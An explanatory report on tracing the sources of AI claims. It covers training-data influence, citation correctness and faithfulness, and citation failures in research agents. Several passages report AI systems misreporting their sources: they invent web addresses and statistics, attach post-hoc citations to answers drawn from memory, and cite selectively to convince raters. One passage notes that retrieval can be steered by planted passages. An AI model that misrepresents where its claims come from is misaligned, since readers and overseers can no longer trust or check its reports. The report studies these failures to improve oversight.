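# Tracking the sources of AI claims as a way to make AI truthful

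## What does it mean for an AI's claim to have a source?

In AI research, a claim's provenance is the record of where it came from. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write fluently on almost any subject, but some of what they write is false. Some researchers therefore propose that AI systems keep each claim tied to a source, which could be a web page the system retrieved, a document in its training data, or, as the research organisation Forethought suggests, an entry in a graph of claims and evidence. A reader who cannot tell whether a claim is true could then at least examine its source.

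The word "source" has four meanings in this work, and a link that is accurate under one meaning can be useless under another. The confusion starts because a model can arrive at an answer in two ways.

### Answers from parameters and answers from retrieved text

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Given some text, it computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. A program picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating this until the answer is complete. Training sets the parameters. The model predicts the next token in one passage after another, and each time the training program measures the error and shifts the same parameters slightly to make the right token more probable.

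This training procedure keeps no record of which document contributed what. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* describes training as a series of slight adjustments that leave no copies of the training text in the model, although models can still reproduce some passages word for word. The amount of training text per parameter also matters. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) reports that OLMo-2-32B, an open model with about 32 billion parameters, was trained on 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens, or more than 140 tokens per parameter. If a user asks such a model for a reference, it generates one by predicting likely tokens, as it does with all its text, so the reference can look right but point to a source that doesn't exist.

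Retrieval gives the model something to cite. The system sends a query to a search engine or a document collection and copies the best results into the model's input. The model then computes its answer from the question and the retrieved text together, with its parameters unchanged. Because the system handles identifiable documents, it can keep their addresses and attach them to the answer. Todd Carpenter, who directs the information-standards body NISO, writes in its *For AI Systems, Provenance Is Fundamental to Building Knowledge, Trust, and Assessment* (2026) that base models cannot attribute specific facts, while retrieval systems can retain source information. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) also makes this distinction, with separate tests for answers from internal knowledge, answers from search, and answers that must stick to a given document.

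Even with retrieval, the record covers what went into the model's input, which may differ from what shaped the answer. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The Attribution Blind Spot*, point out that a retrieved page often repeats something from the training data. The model can then produce the same sentence from either source, and a reader can't tell from the sentence which one it used. In tests on nine model variants, they tried to detect whether the training data had included a supplied passage. Measures based on the probability the model gave the text scored 0.55 to 0.60, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Measures that compared the model's internal activity with and without the passage scored 0.71 to 0.95. But these detect earlier exposure to the passage, and don't establish whether a particular answer came from the training data or the retrieved page.

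Asking the model does not settle where a claim came from either. In *Context or Knowledge*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) gave four models a one-sentence document and a factual question, such as the capital of France, then asked whether the answer had come from the document or from the model's own knowledge. Before asking, they edited the model's cache, the stored intermediate results that later tokens draw on. Deleting or replacing the document in the cache never changed the model's report. Transplanting the cached question and answer from a run with a different kind of document reversed the report every time, even though the visible words and the document in the edited run stayed the same. The report therefore has some basis, because it depends on a trace left over from answering. But the experiment kept only runs in which the report was as expected before any editing, so it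 does not establish that such reports are accurate in general.

### Influence, text match, support and custody

Liu and colleagues built a tool that searches a model's training data for wording identical to the model's output. When an OLMo model answered that "The space needle was built for the 1962 World Fair", the tool found those words in the model's training documents. Whether these documents are the "source" of the claim depends on what relation to the claim a source must have.

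**Influence** is causal. A document influenced the claim if the model would have answered differently had its training left that document out. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, set out the usual definition: remove one training example, retrain the model, and measure the change. Write L for the loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the answer *a*. Let θ stand for the model's parameters and θ₋d for its parameters after retraining without document *d*. Then:

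influence of *d* on *a* = L(*a*, θ₋d) − L(*a*, θ)

A positive value means that the answer becomes less probable without the document. Any single page about the Space Needle would probably score close to zero. If many pages connect the tower with the fair, the model can still learn the fact when one is removed, even though the pages together account for the answer. Sindlinger and colleagues list this failure to capture group effects among the definition's known weaknesses. Retraining once per document also takes far too much computation for a large model, so researchers estimate influence instead.

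**Text match** means that the same words occur in the answer and in a document, whatever the cause. A list of popular misconceptions that includes the Space Needle sentence would match just as well as an encyclopedia entry that includes it. Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat their matches as causes of the answer or as evidence for it.

A document **supports** a claim if a careful person who read it would have good reason to accept the claim. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) describes a common test from earlier work, which is whether one can properly say "According to P, s", where P is the document and s is the claim. A guidebook with the line "Seattle put up its famous tower for the fair of 1962" passes, given enough context to identify the tower, though it shares few words with the model's sentence.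 The guidebook could even have appeared after the model's training ended, and then it could not have influenced the answer.

Worledge and colleagues fit these three relations into one scheme. Given a claim z, a scoring function v and a threshold α, the claim's sources are all documents s for which v(z, s) ≥ α. The relation is influence if v measures the document's effect on the model's output, text match if v is 1 when the claim's exact words appear in the document and 0 otherwise, and support if v tests whether the document entails the claim. Much of the confusion in the field comes from calling all three relations "attribution".

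**Custody** falls outside the scheme because it concerns the document's own history: who made and published it, and whether anyone has altered it since. For the Space Needle page, the questions are whether it came from a city archive or an anonymous website, and whether someone has changed the date. Reading the page cannot settle these questions because, as *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) shows formally, anyone who can write a message can also include a false statement of its origin. Authentication needs something a forger cannot produce, such as a code computed with a secret key. The industry coalition C2PA works on chain of custody for digital content. Carpenter argues that generative AI breaks that chain of custody.

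Experiments confirm that influence and support can diverge. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal et al., 2024) traced the factual answers of a model with 8 billion parameters through 160 billion tokens of training text. It measured influence by training the finished model for one more step on a retrieved passage and checking how much the probability of the answer rose. The paper's own method was best at finding influential passages, but BM25, a decades-old keyword-search formula that scores documents by the query words they contain, was better at finding passages that contained the fact. Some of the influential passages had only reinforced the model's expectations about common names or likely kinds of answer. Influence and support aligned more closely as models grew and trained on more text, so the size of the gap in today's largest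 models is uncertain.

### Truthfulness and honesty

None of the four relations is the same as truth, and truth differs from honesty. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) drew the distinction that most later work follows. It defines an AI system as truthful if it states S only when S is true, and as honest if it states S only when it believes S. A system that never states anything satisfies both definitions, so developers must also aim for usefulness.

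Evans and colleagues preferred truthfulness to honesty as the standard. Checking honesty requires a way to find out what an AI system believes, and it is unclear whether the idea of belief fits every system. Also, if training rewards both honesty and some convenient falsehood, a system can satisfy both demands by coming to believe the falsehood, which they call strategic delusion. Since no system can be right about everything, they proposed a rule only against "negligent falsehoods", which are statements that AI systems of the day should have been able to recognise as unacceptably likely to be false.

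Provenance is on the truthfulness side of this division. A link from the Space Needle claim to a history of the fair is evidence about Seattle, not about what the model believes.

### The argument for provenance

A truthfulness standard needs someone to judge what is true. Evans and colleagues saw a dilemma when an AI system understands a subject better than its evaluators do. If the evaluators penalise every claim they cannot verify, users lose the benefit of the system's knowledge, but if they let such claims pass, the system can state falsehoods freely. In 2021 the group thought human experts could still outperform AI on almost all questions, but expected this to end if progress continued.

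The argument for using provenance to align AI systems, that is, to make them behave as people intend, is that it replaces a hard judgement with an easier one. An overseer who cannot tell whether a claim is true can often tell whether a document supports it. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) ran the first prominent test of this argument at OpenAI, in *WebGPT*. They reasoned that claims can be technical, subjective or vague, whereas comparing a claim with a passage mostly takes reading. Unambiguous instructions are also easier to write for the comparison, so raters agree more often and the model trains on cleaner data. *Beyond fabrication* (2026), a study of wrongly sourced numbers in papers by AI agents, cites earlier findings that people reliably judge whether a source supports a claim.

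WebGPT was a version of the language model GPT-3 that could use text commands to search the web, follow links and save quotations. It then wrote an answer from those quotations. The researchers collected about 6,000 demonstrations by people using the same browser and about 21,500 comparisons in which people judged two answers and their references. They used around 16,000 comparisons to train a second model to score candidate answers, and kept the rest for evaluation. Raters preferred the best version's answers to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time.

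Three months later, *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) presented GopherCite, a DeepMind system that attached a quotation to each answer. A constraint on the model's output ensured that the quotation matched the retrieved page exactly. Raters marked an answer "plausible" if it was a reasonable reply, and "supported" if the quotation was "sufficient to convince you that the whole answer is true". The best versions met both conditions on 80% of the short factual questions tested and 67% of those that called for explanations. When the system could decline the roughly 30% of questions on which it scored worst, the figures rose to about 90% and 80%.

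The same group then tested GopherCite on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. Raters found 59.3% of its answers plausible and supported. In a separate evaluation, raters who saw reference answers but no quotations judged only 22.4% truthful. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted a page about the company's slogan. When asked what firemen do to houses containing controversial books, it answered that they burn them and quoted text about the novel *Fahrenheit 451*.

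Careless rating explains only part of this. Menick and colleagues noticed that the format itself makes such errors more likely, because hardly anyone publishes a page explaining that Red Bull does not cause wings to grow. A system can quote the drink's slogan to support the false answer but has nothing to quote for the true one. Debunking articles do exist for the myth that people use a tenth of their brains, and GopherCite found one and answered correctly.

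WebGPT did much better on TruthfulQA, with 75% of its answers true, though only 54% were both true and informative. The two evaluations differed in too many ways for a direct comparison, but the choice of sources may explain part of the gap. GopherCite used whatever pages Google returned, while Nakano and colleagues told WebGPT's raters and demonstrators to favour trustworthy references. They credit this instruction, together with the search engine's own filtering, for part of WebGPT's improvement over GPT-3.

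### What the argument needs

The argument from easier judgement works only if the link is accurate, someone checks it, and the source is good.

An accurate source means different things to different users. A reader who wants to know whether to accept a claim needs a document that supports it. A developer who wants to know why a model went wrong needs the documents that influenced it, and a supporting citation is little help with that. Menick and colleagues did not try to ensure that GopherCite's quotations reflected the reasons for its answers. Some true claims also can't be supported by a short quotation. For example, to support "No US President was ever an AI researcher" with quotations, one would have to list every president's occupations.

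Source tracking depends on readers checking the sources, and this is the premise that developers control least. Nakano and colleagues warned that citations make answers look more authoritative, and that people already tend to rely too much on automated systems. If readers see a citation but never open it, it can raise their confidence in a false claim as easily as in a true one.

It is hard to guarantee good sources by approving a list of publishers. Approved sources would still contain errors, as Wikipedia does, and no list would cover every claim of interest. Even when each document is sound, the selection can mislead. For example, a system might cite one striking study and omit several failed replications. Training can encourage this if it rewards a model for citing references that raters find convincing, and Nakano and colleagues expected the problem to get worse as models became more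 capable. Both teams suggested debate as a partial remedy, with models searching for evidence against a claim as well as for it.

Three tests show whether provenance is worth having when these premises are only partly true. The most direct is oversight, meaning whether sources help users catch more false answers and help developers find and repair more of the faults that produce them. The second is contestability, meaning whether a person harmed by a false claim can challenge it, have someone examine it, and get it corrected. Evans and colleagues imagined bodies that would rule on disputed AI statements, and worried that political interests might capture them. The third is resistance to manipulation, because a system that relies on documents gives people a reason to plant them. According to *ProvenAI* (2026), even an attacker who cannot forge or poison documents may still steer a system's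 conclusions by influencing which passages it retrieves, since passages that the answer never cites can still shape it.

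## When a chatbot cites a page, does the page support the claim, and did the model use it?

A citation is correct if the cited page supports the sentence it is attached to. It is faithful if the model relied on that page when it wrote the sentence. Faithfulness therefore concerns the influence of text in the model's input rather than of its training data. Most published error rates concern correctness, because anyone with the page and the sentence can check it, whereas checking faithfulness requires an experiment on the model.

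### From question to citation marker

Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, introduced ALCE, a benchmark that later work on citations still uses. Its simplest system shows how retrieval with citations works:

1. A program splits a document collection, such as Wikipedia, into passages of 100 words.
2. The user's question serves as the search query. A search program scores the passages against it and returns the best matches.
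3. The system copies the top five passages into the model's input, each with a number and a title. Instructions and two worked examples show the model how to cite passages by number.
4. The model writes its answer and, after a statement, adds the numbers of one or more passages in brackets.
5. The application turns each number into a link.

The model predicts the marker in step 4 like any other token, and nothing in this system checks that the cited passage influenced the sentence, or even agrees with it. Numbered markers do prevent the model from inventing a page, because the link comes from the system's own records. A model that writes out a full web address instead can invent one.

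Other systems write the answer first and add citations afterwards by searching for a passage that fits each sentence. To compare the two approaches, researchers need a way to score citations.

### Citation recall and citation precision

ALCE scores citations on recall and precision. Recall is the share of sentences that their cited passages fully support. Precision is the share of citations that contribute to that support.

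A separate language model, trained for the task, judges whether one text entails another. A sentence has a recall of 1 if it cites at least one passage and all its cited passages, joined together, entail it. A citation has a precision of 1 if its sentence has a recall of 1 and its passage either entails the sentence on its own or is needed for the cited passages to entail it together.

Here is an invented answer with four sentences and six citations to pages A to E:

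| Sentence | Pages cited | What the pages contain | Recall | Precision of each citation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Space Needle dates from the 1962 World's Fair. | A | A gives this fact | 1 | A: 1 |
| It is 605 feet tall and opened in April 1962. | B, C | B gives the height, C the opening date | 1 | B: 1, C: 1 |
| John Graham's firm designed it. | D, E | D names the firm, E lists Seattle hotels | 1 | D: 1, E: 0 |
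| It has a rotating glass floor. | A | A does not mention the floor | 0 | A: 0 |

Citation recall is 3/4, or 75%, and citation precision is 4/6, or about 67%. Neither page B nor page C supports the whole sentence, but both count toward precision because removing either one would leave part of the sentence unsupported. Page E doesn't count because it adds nothing to page D.

The last sentence is true but scores zero because its citation does not support it. Conversely, GopherCite's false answer that Red Bull gives you wings could get full marks because the quotation it cites, about the company's slogan, supports it. A system can get nearly perfect citation scores by copying the top search result and citing it, so Gao and colleagues also scored fluency and whether the answer contained the right facts.

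The automatic judge agreed with human annotators on 85% of recall judgements and 78% of precision judgements. But its scores become less reliable when a system uses them to choose its answers. In one test, the system wrote four answers to each question and kept the one with the highest automatic recall. On a sample of factual questions, this raised the automatic score from 75.3% to 83.9%, but the human score rose only about half as much, from 74.7% to 79.3%.

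In 2023, ChatGPT's citation recall was 74% on the benchmark's factual questions about Wikipedia topics and 51% on its "how" and "why" questions. Commercial AI search engines did no better. A 2023 audit, cited in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026), found that only 51.5% of their sentences were fully supported by citations.

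### Citing while writing or afterwards

Gao and colleagues found that ChatGPT's citations were much better when it cited passages as it wrote. When it instead answered the factual questions without seeing any passages, and a program then attached the closest-matching passage to each sentence, citation recall fell from 74% to 27%. The answers were nearly as accurate, but their wording often resembled none of the retrieved passages, which made a match hard to find.

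That comparison changed two things, since the model that cited afterwards had also written its answer without documents. *A Library of LLM Intrinsics for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) kept the answers the same. Llama-3.1-70B wrote answers from retrieved passages, with citations. The researchers then removed the citations and had an 8-billion-parameter model trained for the task add new ones. Recall fell from 61.4% to 54.8% and precision rose from 58.1% to 65.9%, so the combined score hardly changed. The big loss in the 2023 experiment therefore probably came more from writing without documents than from citing late.

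In *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025) compared four methods that cite while writing with four that add citations afterwards (post-hoc), using four datasets. Two annotators from a university library checked 100 answers per method and dataset. They found every claim properly backed in 78% of the answers with post-hoc citations and 69% of those with citations written along the way. But which kind did better depended on the task. On a fact-checking dataset, the best method that cited while writing scored 94% on a combined measure of precision and recall, against 75% for its post-hoc counterpart. The methods also differed in many ways besides timing. Adding retrieval produced the largest and most consistent gains in both groups.

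### Invented references

The most basic failure is a citation to a page that never existed. In April 2026, Rao and colleagues reported testing the web addresses that ten commercial models and research agents had cited in answers to 100 research queries. They counted an address as dead if it returned an error or failed to connect, and as invented if the Wayback Machine, a public archive of the web, also had no copy of it. They did not count pages that merely blocked their automated visits.

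Depending on the system, 3% to 13% of the cited addresses counted as invented under this definition, and 5% to 18% were dead. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research, an agent that writes long reports, had the highest rates of both. Chat models with search also produced invented addresses, at rates of 3.0% to 8.8%.

The researchers also put expert-written questions from 32 fields to three models and collected 168,021 web addresses from the answers. Dead links made up 4.2% of the addresses from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 8.5% from GPT-5.1 and 9.4% from Claude Sonnet 4.5. Claude's rate ranged from 4.0% in mathematics to 17.4% in healthcare and medicine.

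Dead links can have different causes. For four of OpenAI's search models, the archive had no copy of any dead link they cited, which suggests that the models made up the addresses rather than copying them from search results. For OpenAI's research agent, about two thirds of the dead links had once led to real pages, so its search index was probably out of date.

The true rates of invented links could be lower than Rao and colleagues report, even though they call their figures lower bounds. A real page would count as invented if it disappeared before the archive saved it. The tested models date from 2025 or earlier, so current products may do better or worse.

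This failure is easy to fix. The same researchers wrote a short program that checks whether an address works and looks it up in the archive, and let three models call it while they answered. The share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Another 10% to 20% of addresses remained unclassified, mostly because of paywalls, timeouts and blocks on automated visits. GPT-5 nano, a much smaller model, called the checker but kept proposing links that the checker had flagged. Even a perfect link checker establishes only that a page exists, not whether it supports the claim.

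### Wrong and misleading sources

In March 2025, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University published *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* in Columbia Journalism Review. The researchers tested eight AI search tools, including ChatGPT Search, Perplexity, Gemini and Grok. They gave each tool one excerpt from each of 200 articles, ten from each of 20 publishers, and asked for the article's headline, publisher, date and web address, for a total of 1,600 queries. They meant the task to be easy, since a Google search for each excerpt returned the original article in the first three results.

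When the tools could not answer accurately, they generally gave wrong or speculative answers instead of declining. Paid versions gave more confidently wrong answers than free ones. Some tools invented links, and some cited syndicated or copied versions of an article instead of the original. In the previous section's terms, citing a copy is a failure of custody, because the reader learns the wrong publisher even if the text supports the claim. A licensing deal between a publisher and an AI company did not guarantee accurate citation.

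A larger audit, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), followed in October 2025. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC worked with 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries. Their journalists asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity news questions in 14 languages and judged more than 3,000 answers. DW's *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, a summary by a participating broadcaster, reports that 31% of the answers had serious sourcing problems (missing, misleading or incorrect attributions), 20% had major accuracy problems, and 45% had at least one significant issue of any kind. Gemini did worst, with significant issues in 76% of its answers, largely because of poor sourcing.

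The 31% includes answers that gave no source where journalists thought one was needed, so it is not a rate of unsupported citations. It also can't be combined with the Tow Center's results to show a trend, because identifying an article from an excerpt is a different task from answering a question about the news. DW does report some improvement over an earlier BBC study. All these assistants have changed since they were tested.

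A chatbot may cite a page that doesn't support its claim because it saw only a fragment of the page. In *On-Device Deep Research at 4B*, Chaganti (2026) had a small model that runs on a laptop write research briefs from academic papers. When the model saw the first 400 characters of each source, an automatic judge found support for 45% of its cited claims. With 1,500 characters, the figure rose to 58%. Replacing the model's search results with papers that human experts had cited did not change the 58% figure. Better search helped the model cite the right papers, but did not make its claims match them more closely. More text may not always help. Chaganti notes that an earlier study found worse citations with full pages than with selected snippets.

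### Citations attached to answers from memory

A correct citation can still misrepresent where the answer came from. If a user asks for the capital of Germany and the search returns a page that names Berlin, the model may take the answer from the page, or it may produce "Berlin" from its parameters and then cite the page because its text matches the answer.

*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls the second process post-rationalization. It defines a citation as faithful if the document was among those retrieved, supports the statement and had a causal effect on it. Citations added in a separate step after the answer is complete are therefore unfaithful by design. Citations written along with the answer may or may not be faithful. Chaganti and others use "faithfulness" for what this report calls citation correctness.

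To look for post-rationalization, Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to answer from documents. They gave it questions that people had typed into Google, each with five Wikipedia passages, and recorded which passage it cited for each statement. They then copied a cited statement, usually a fragment of two to four tokens such as "Emperor penguin", to the end of a different passage and asked the question again. The model may cite that altered passage if it chooses citations by matching words rather than by what it relied on.

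When the words were added to a passage from outside the original five, Command R+ cited that passage in 12% of cases (116 of 936). The rate was 57% for passages the model had judged relevant but not cited, and 55% for passages it had already cited for something else. These rates cover only the 63% to 70% of reruns in which the original statement appeared again.

The paper's abstract presents the highest of these figures as "up to 57%" of citations lacking faithfulness, but the test doesn't show this about the model's ordinary citations. The 57% is how often a planted phrase attracted a citation under one condition. The original citation might have been faithful even if a planted phrase could later lead the model to cite something else.

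### The 2026 reproduction

In September 2026, Khan and Bhuyan repeated the test on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a much smaller open model, in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*. They required exactly one citation per sentence and planted four consecutive words from the model's answer. In one case, the model had correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight*, citing an article about Ledger. The researchers then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary, although the article about Ledger was still in its input.

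On three datasets drawn from Wikipedia, 9% to 15% of citations moved to a relevant but previously uncited passage after planting, compared with 2.9% on a fourth dataset made of other web pages.

Khan and Bhuyan also added a control that the original test lacked. They measured how often the model cites the altered passage when the planted words are absent, and subtracted that from the rate with the words present:

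effect of planting = P(cites passage | words planted) − P(cites passage | words absent)

In this main version of the test, the control deletes the planted words, which restores the original input exactly. The model always gives the same output for the same input, so it repeats its original answer. The test includes only cases where that answer did not cite the passage for the claim, so the control rate is zero. Subtracting it therefore does not explain the fall from 57% to between 9% and 15%.

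The fall must come from other differences between the studies, such as the model, the scoring and possibly the citation rule. Command R+ could cite several passages for one statement, so it could add the altered passage without dropping the original, whereas in the newer test the altered passage had to replace it. When the planted words went into a passage from outside the original set, the two studies got similar results on the dataset they shared, with 12% in the original study and 10.8% in the reproduction. The studies differed mainly on relevant passages, where a few added words can make the passage look like real evidence.

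The control did overturn a different result. The researchers planted words in a passage that the answer already cited for another sentence, then counted any citation of that passage. The raw rates were 79% to 90%, but the rate without planting was 100%, because they had chosen only passages that the answer cited. When they counted only citations for the planted claim, planting had an effect of 11 to 20 percentage points. Wallat and colleagues also looked for citations for the planted statement itself, so the control would probably have removed little of their 55%.

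Both studies depend on a debatable interpretation of the test. The altered passage does contain the words of the planted answer, so a model told to answer only from the passages could cite it because it is following that instruction. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge this objection but did not check by hand how often it applies. The tests show at least that the choice of citation marker depends partly on text match, so the marker alone is poor evidence that the passage influenced the answer.

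Training a model to give correct answers does not seem to make it cite planted passages less often. Khan and Bhuyan tested three search agents that other groups had built from the same Qwen model by rewarding correct final answers. Two cited planted passages about as often as the original model did, and the third did so slightly more often on one dataset. The study could reliably detect only changes of about seven percentage points or more, so it may have missed a smaller improvement. The researchers also gave the agents fixed passages instead of letting them search as they had in training.

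### Measuring use by removing passages

Removing a passage tests more directly whether the model used it. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) splits the retrieved text into sentences, deletes random subsets of them, and measures how likely the model still is to give its original answer.

Suppose there are *d* sentences. Let *vᵢ* be 1 if sentence *i* stays in the input and 0 if it goes, and let *f*(*v*) be the probability that the model gives to its original answer with the sentences that remain. ContextCite fits a simple formula to the results:

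log[*f*(*v*) / (1 − *f*(*v*))] ≈ *b* + *w*₁*v*₁ + *w*₂*v*₂ + … + *w*_d*v*_d

The left side converts the probability to a scale without upper or lower limits, because a sum can take any value. The constant *b* is the estimate with every sentence removed. Each weight *wᵢ* is the score of sentence *i*, and a large positive weight means that removing the sentence makes the answer much less probable. To score one statement within a longer answer, the method uses the probability of that statement given the text before it.

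Removing one sentence at a time would take one run of the model per sentence. ContextCite needs fewer runs because an answer usually depends on only a few sentences, and its fitting procedure favours solutions in which most weights are zero. In an example about the weather in Antarctica, it scored 98 sentences with 32 extra runs and found two that mattered most. Across three benchmarks and two small models, 32 runs were enough to match or beat the simpler methods the researchers tried.

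Thirty-two runs per answer is still a lot of computation for a service with many users, although each run only scores an existing answer. Longer documents make each run slower. The method also requires the probabilities that the model assigns to a given text, so an outside auditor may be unable to use it on a closed product.

*Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) presents AT2, a method that reduces the computation needed to estimate which passages a model used. As a language model writes, components called attention heads assign weights to the earlier tokens. Only some heads track the passages that matter for an answer, so AT2 uses removal experiments on a set of training examples to learn how much to rely on each head. For a new answer, it combines weights the model has already computed. In the paper's tests, AT2 was about as accurate as methods that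 repeat the removals for every answer, and several times faster.

The removal test can miss a page's influence when the model can produce the answer without it. If "Berlin" is highly probable with or without the page, the page gets a low score even if the model used it. The test measures whether the output depends on a source, and, as with influence in training, a second sufficient source can hide that dependence. A low score therefore means that the model did not need the page, though it may still have used it.

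### When an unfaithful citation matters

If a citation is unfaithful, meaning the model didn't use the cited page to reach its answer, a reader who wants to know whether Berlin is the capital of Germany loses little, because the page supports the claim either way. Saxena and colleagues' annotators found that citations added after the answer was written were at least as well supported overall as those generated with it, even though adding them afterwards makes them unfaithful by design.

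A citation that a model finds after answering from memory is especially weak evidence on disputed questions, because the model can usually find a page that supports either side. If the pages had determined the answer, they could have led the model to the opposite conclusion, but the reader can't tell from the link whether they did. Wallat and colleagues also point to law and medicine, where documents can be too complex for a simple check of support. Readers who can't judge the evidence have to trust that the system used it properly, and that trust is misplaced if the model didn't use the cited page.

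For someone overseeing the system, faithfulness matters even when every answer is correct. Suppose a hospital corrects a dosage on the page that its chatbot cites. The correction will change the chatbot's answers if they depend on the page, but if they come from memory, the chatbot may keep giving the old dosage while citing the corrected page. A check of citation correctness would catch this only after the page had changed, whereas a removal test could warn of it beforehand. Removal can also help explain an existing error. If a model misreads a passage, a search for supporting text may find nothing, but removal can identify the misread passage.

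Khan and Bhuyan propose training models to cite faithfully by planting words in passages the model did not cite and penalising it when its citation moves to those passages, but they have not tried this. A model could learn to ignore planted words and still answer from memory, so developers would also need a removal test to check whether it had started to rely on the pages it cites.

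## Do citations stay accurate when AI agents research in many steps?

A chatbot that searches once can copy a page's address from its search results into its answer. A research agent, such as the "deep research" products from OpenAI and Google, may run dozens of searches and rewrite what it finds several times before producing a report. Each rewrite can break the link between a claim and the page it came from.

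### How a research agent works

Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, studied three open-source research agents: Nvidia's AI-Q, MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit. In May 2026 these held the top three places among open-source systems on the leaderboard of DeepResearch Bench, a set of research tasks. Each system is a team of language models with separate jobs, and they divide the work in broadly the same way. A link can break at every step:

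1. A model plans the work by splitting the question into smaller ones. It can drop a condition. Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, give the example of a job search in which the agent ignores the words "full-time". The report's citations may then be accurate but answer the wrong question.
2. Another model searches the web and extracts snippets from the pages or summarises them. A snippet can lose the context that gave it its meaning.
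3. A third model writes notes on what the search found, with citations. It can add something that none of the pages contains, or leave out a citation.
4. A lead model, called the orchestrator, merges the notes. It can credit one page's claim to another page. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (2026) also describes agents that fill gaps in the evidence with text that the retrieved pages barely support.
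5. The orchestrator writes and edits the report. It can turn a tentative finding into a firm one, or attach a citation that leads nowhere. MS-Agent's reports sometimes cited the ID numbers of its internal notes instead of web pages.

### How errors accumulate

Suppose that each step keeps a share *p* of the links intact and that a claim passes through *n* steps. Then:

share of links intact at the end = *pⁿ*

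If each of five steps keeps 95% of links, about 77% (0.95⁵) remain. To keep 95% over all five steps, each step would have to keep about 99%.

The formula's assumptions that steps fail independently and that no later step repairs a broken link are not quite true. An orchestrator that goes back to the original page can correct a bad note, while one early mistake can spoil many later claims. Zhan and colleagues looked for mistakes that spread this way and found that 0.2% to 1.8% of planned actions were built on an earlier unsupported claim in the five agents where they could measure it. *n* is the number of times the system rewrites a claim, not the number of searches, since an agent can run many searches in parallel.

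More searching does seem to reduce accuracy, though. In *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026), researchers at the consultancy PwC had 14 language models answer questions by searching the web and writing reports with citations. A program paired each claim with the page it cited and checked that the link worked. A language model then judged whether the page was on the right topic and whether it supported the facts in the claim. For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of the pages were relevant. But the share of claims that the cited page supported ranged from 39% for GPT-5 Mini to 77% for Claude Opus 4.5.

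The researchers then varied the maximum number of tool calls, such as web searches, from 2 to 150. The share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. More than half of GPT-5.4's fall came between 2 and 10 calls. The links kept working and the cited pages stayed relevant, so a reader who only glanced at them would not notice the decline. Onweller and colleagues attribute the decline to information overload.

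The scoring may exaggerate the fall. If a citation came at the end of a passage, the program applied it to all the uncited sentences before it. The judge also scored each cited page separately, so a sentence that needed two pages to support it would fail twice. Both penalties would grow if a model that searches more also combines more sources. The test also compares only the finished report with the web, so it can't show which step went wrong.

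### Which step breaks the link

Hirsch and colleagues located errors by comparing each model's output with the inputs that model received. A sentence passes if the inputs support it, those inputs carry citations, and the sentence repeats the citations it needs. Otherwise it has one of four faults: the inputs don't support it (a hallucination), it relies on uncited input, it has no citation, or its citations are incomplete. The researchers ran each system on 20 tasks and checked 110 to 200 outputs for each job.

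| Job | AI-Q: mistakes | MS-Agent: mistakes | TrajectoryKit: mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extract snippets from one page | 3.8% | 6.4% | n/a |
| Summarise one page | n/a | 0.9% | 14.9% |
| Summarise all results of a search | 62.0% | n/a | n/a |
| Write research notes | 70.8% | 46.6% | 50.0% |
| Write chapters | n/a | 61.6% | n/a |
| Assemble the final report | 30.9% | 16.8% | 92.5% |

Models that handled one page at a time made few mistakes, while most models that combined pages made many. The choice of model also matters. AI-Q and MS-Agent used their strongest models for the orchestrator, while TrajectoryKit used the same small model for every job. Hirsch and colleagues did not vary the models within a system, so they could not separate the effect of the model from the effect of the job.

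The cited pages supported 58.7% of the sentences that needed a citation in AI-Q's reports, compared with 28.5% for MS-Agent and 7.1% for TrajectoryKit. AI-Q's search summaries, notes and final assembly were right 38%, 29% and 69% of the time, so its reports would be only about 8% accurate if errors multiplied across the steps. One likely reason they did better is that the final report leaves out much of what the earlier models write, including many of their mistakes.

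The researchers then traced each faulty sentence in the final reports to the model that introduced the error. The orchestrator introduced 84.7% of the errors in AI-Q, 52.6% in MS-Agent and all of them in TrajectoryKit. In AI-Q, about 31% of the errors were hallucinations and the rest were citation faults, where the information may be right but the reader can't confirm it from the citation. In TrajectoryKit, 95% were hallucinations. Its orchestrator often invented a precise statistic and cited a page that did not contain it.

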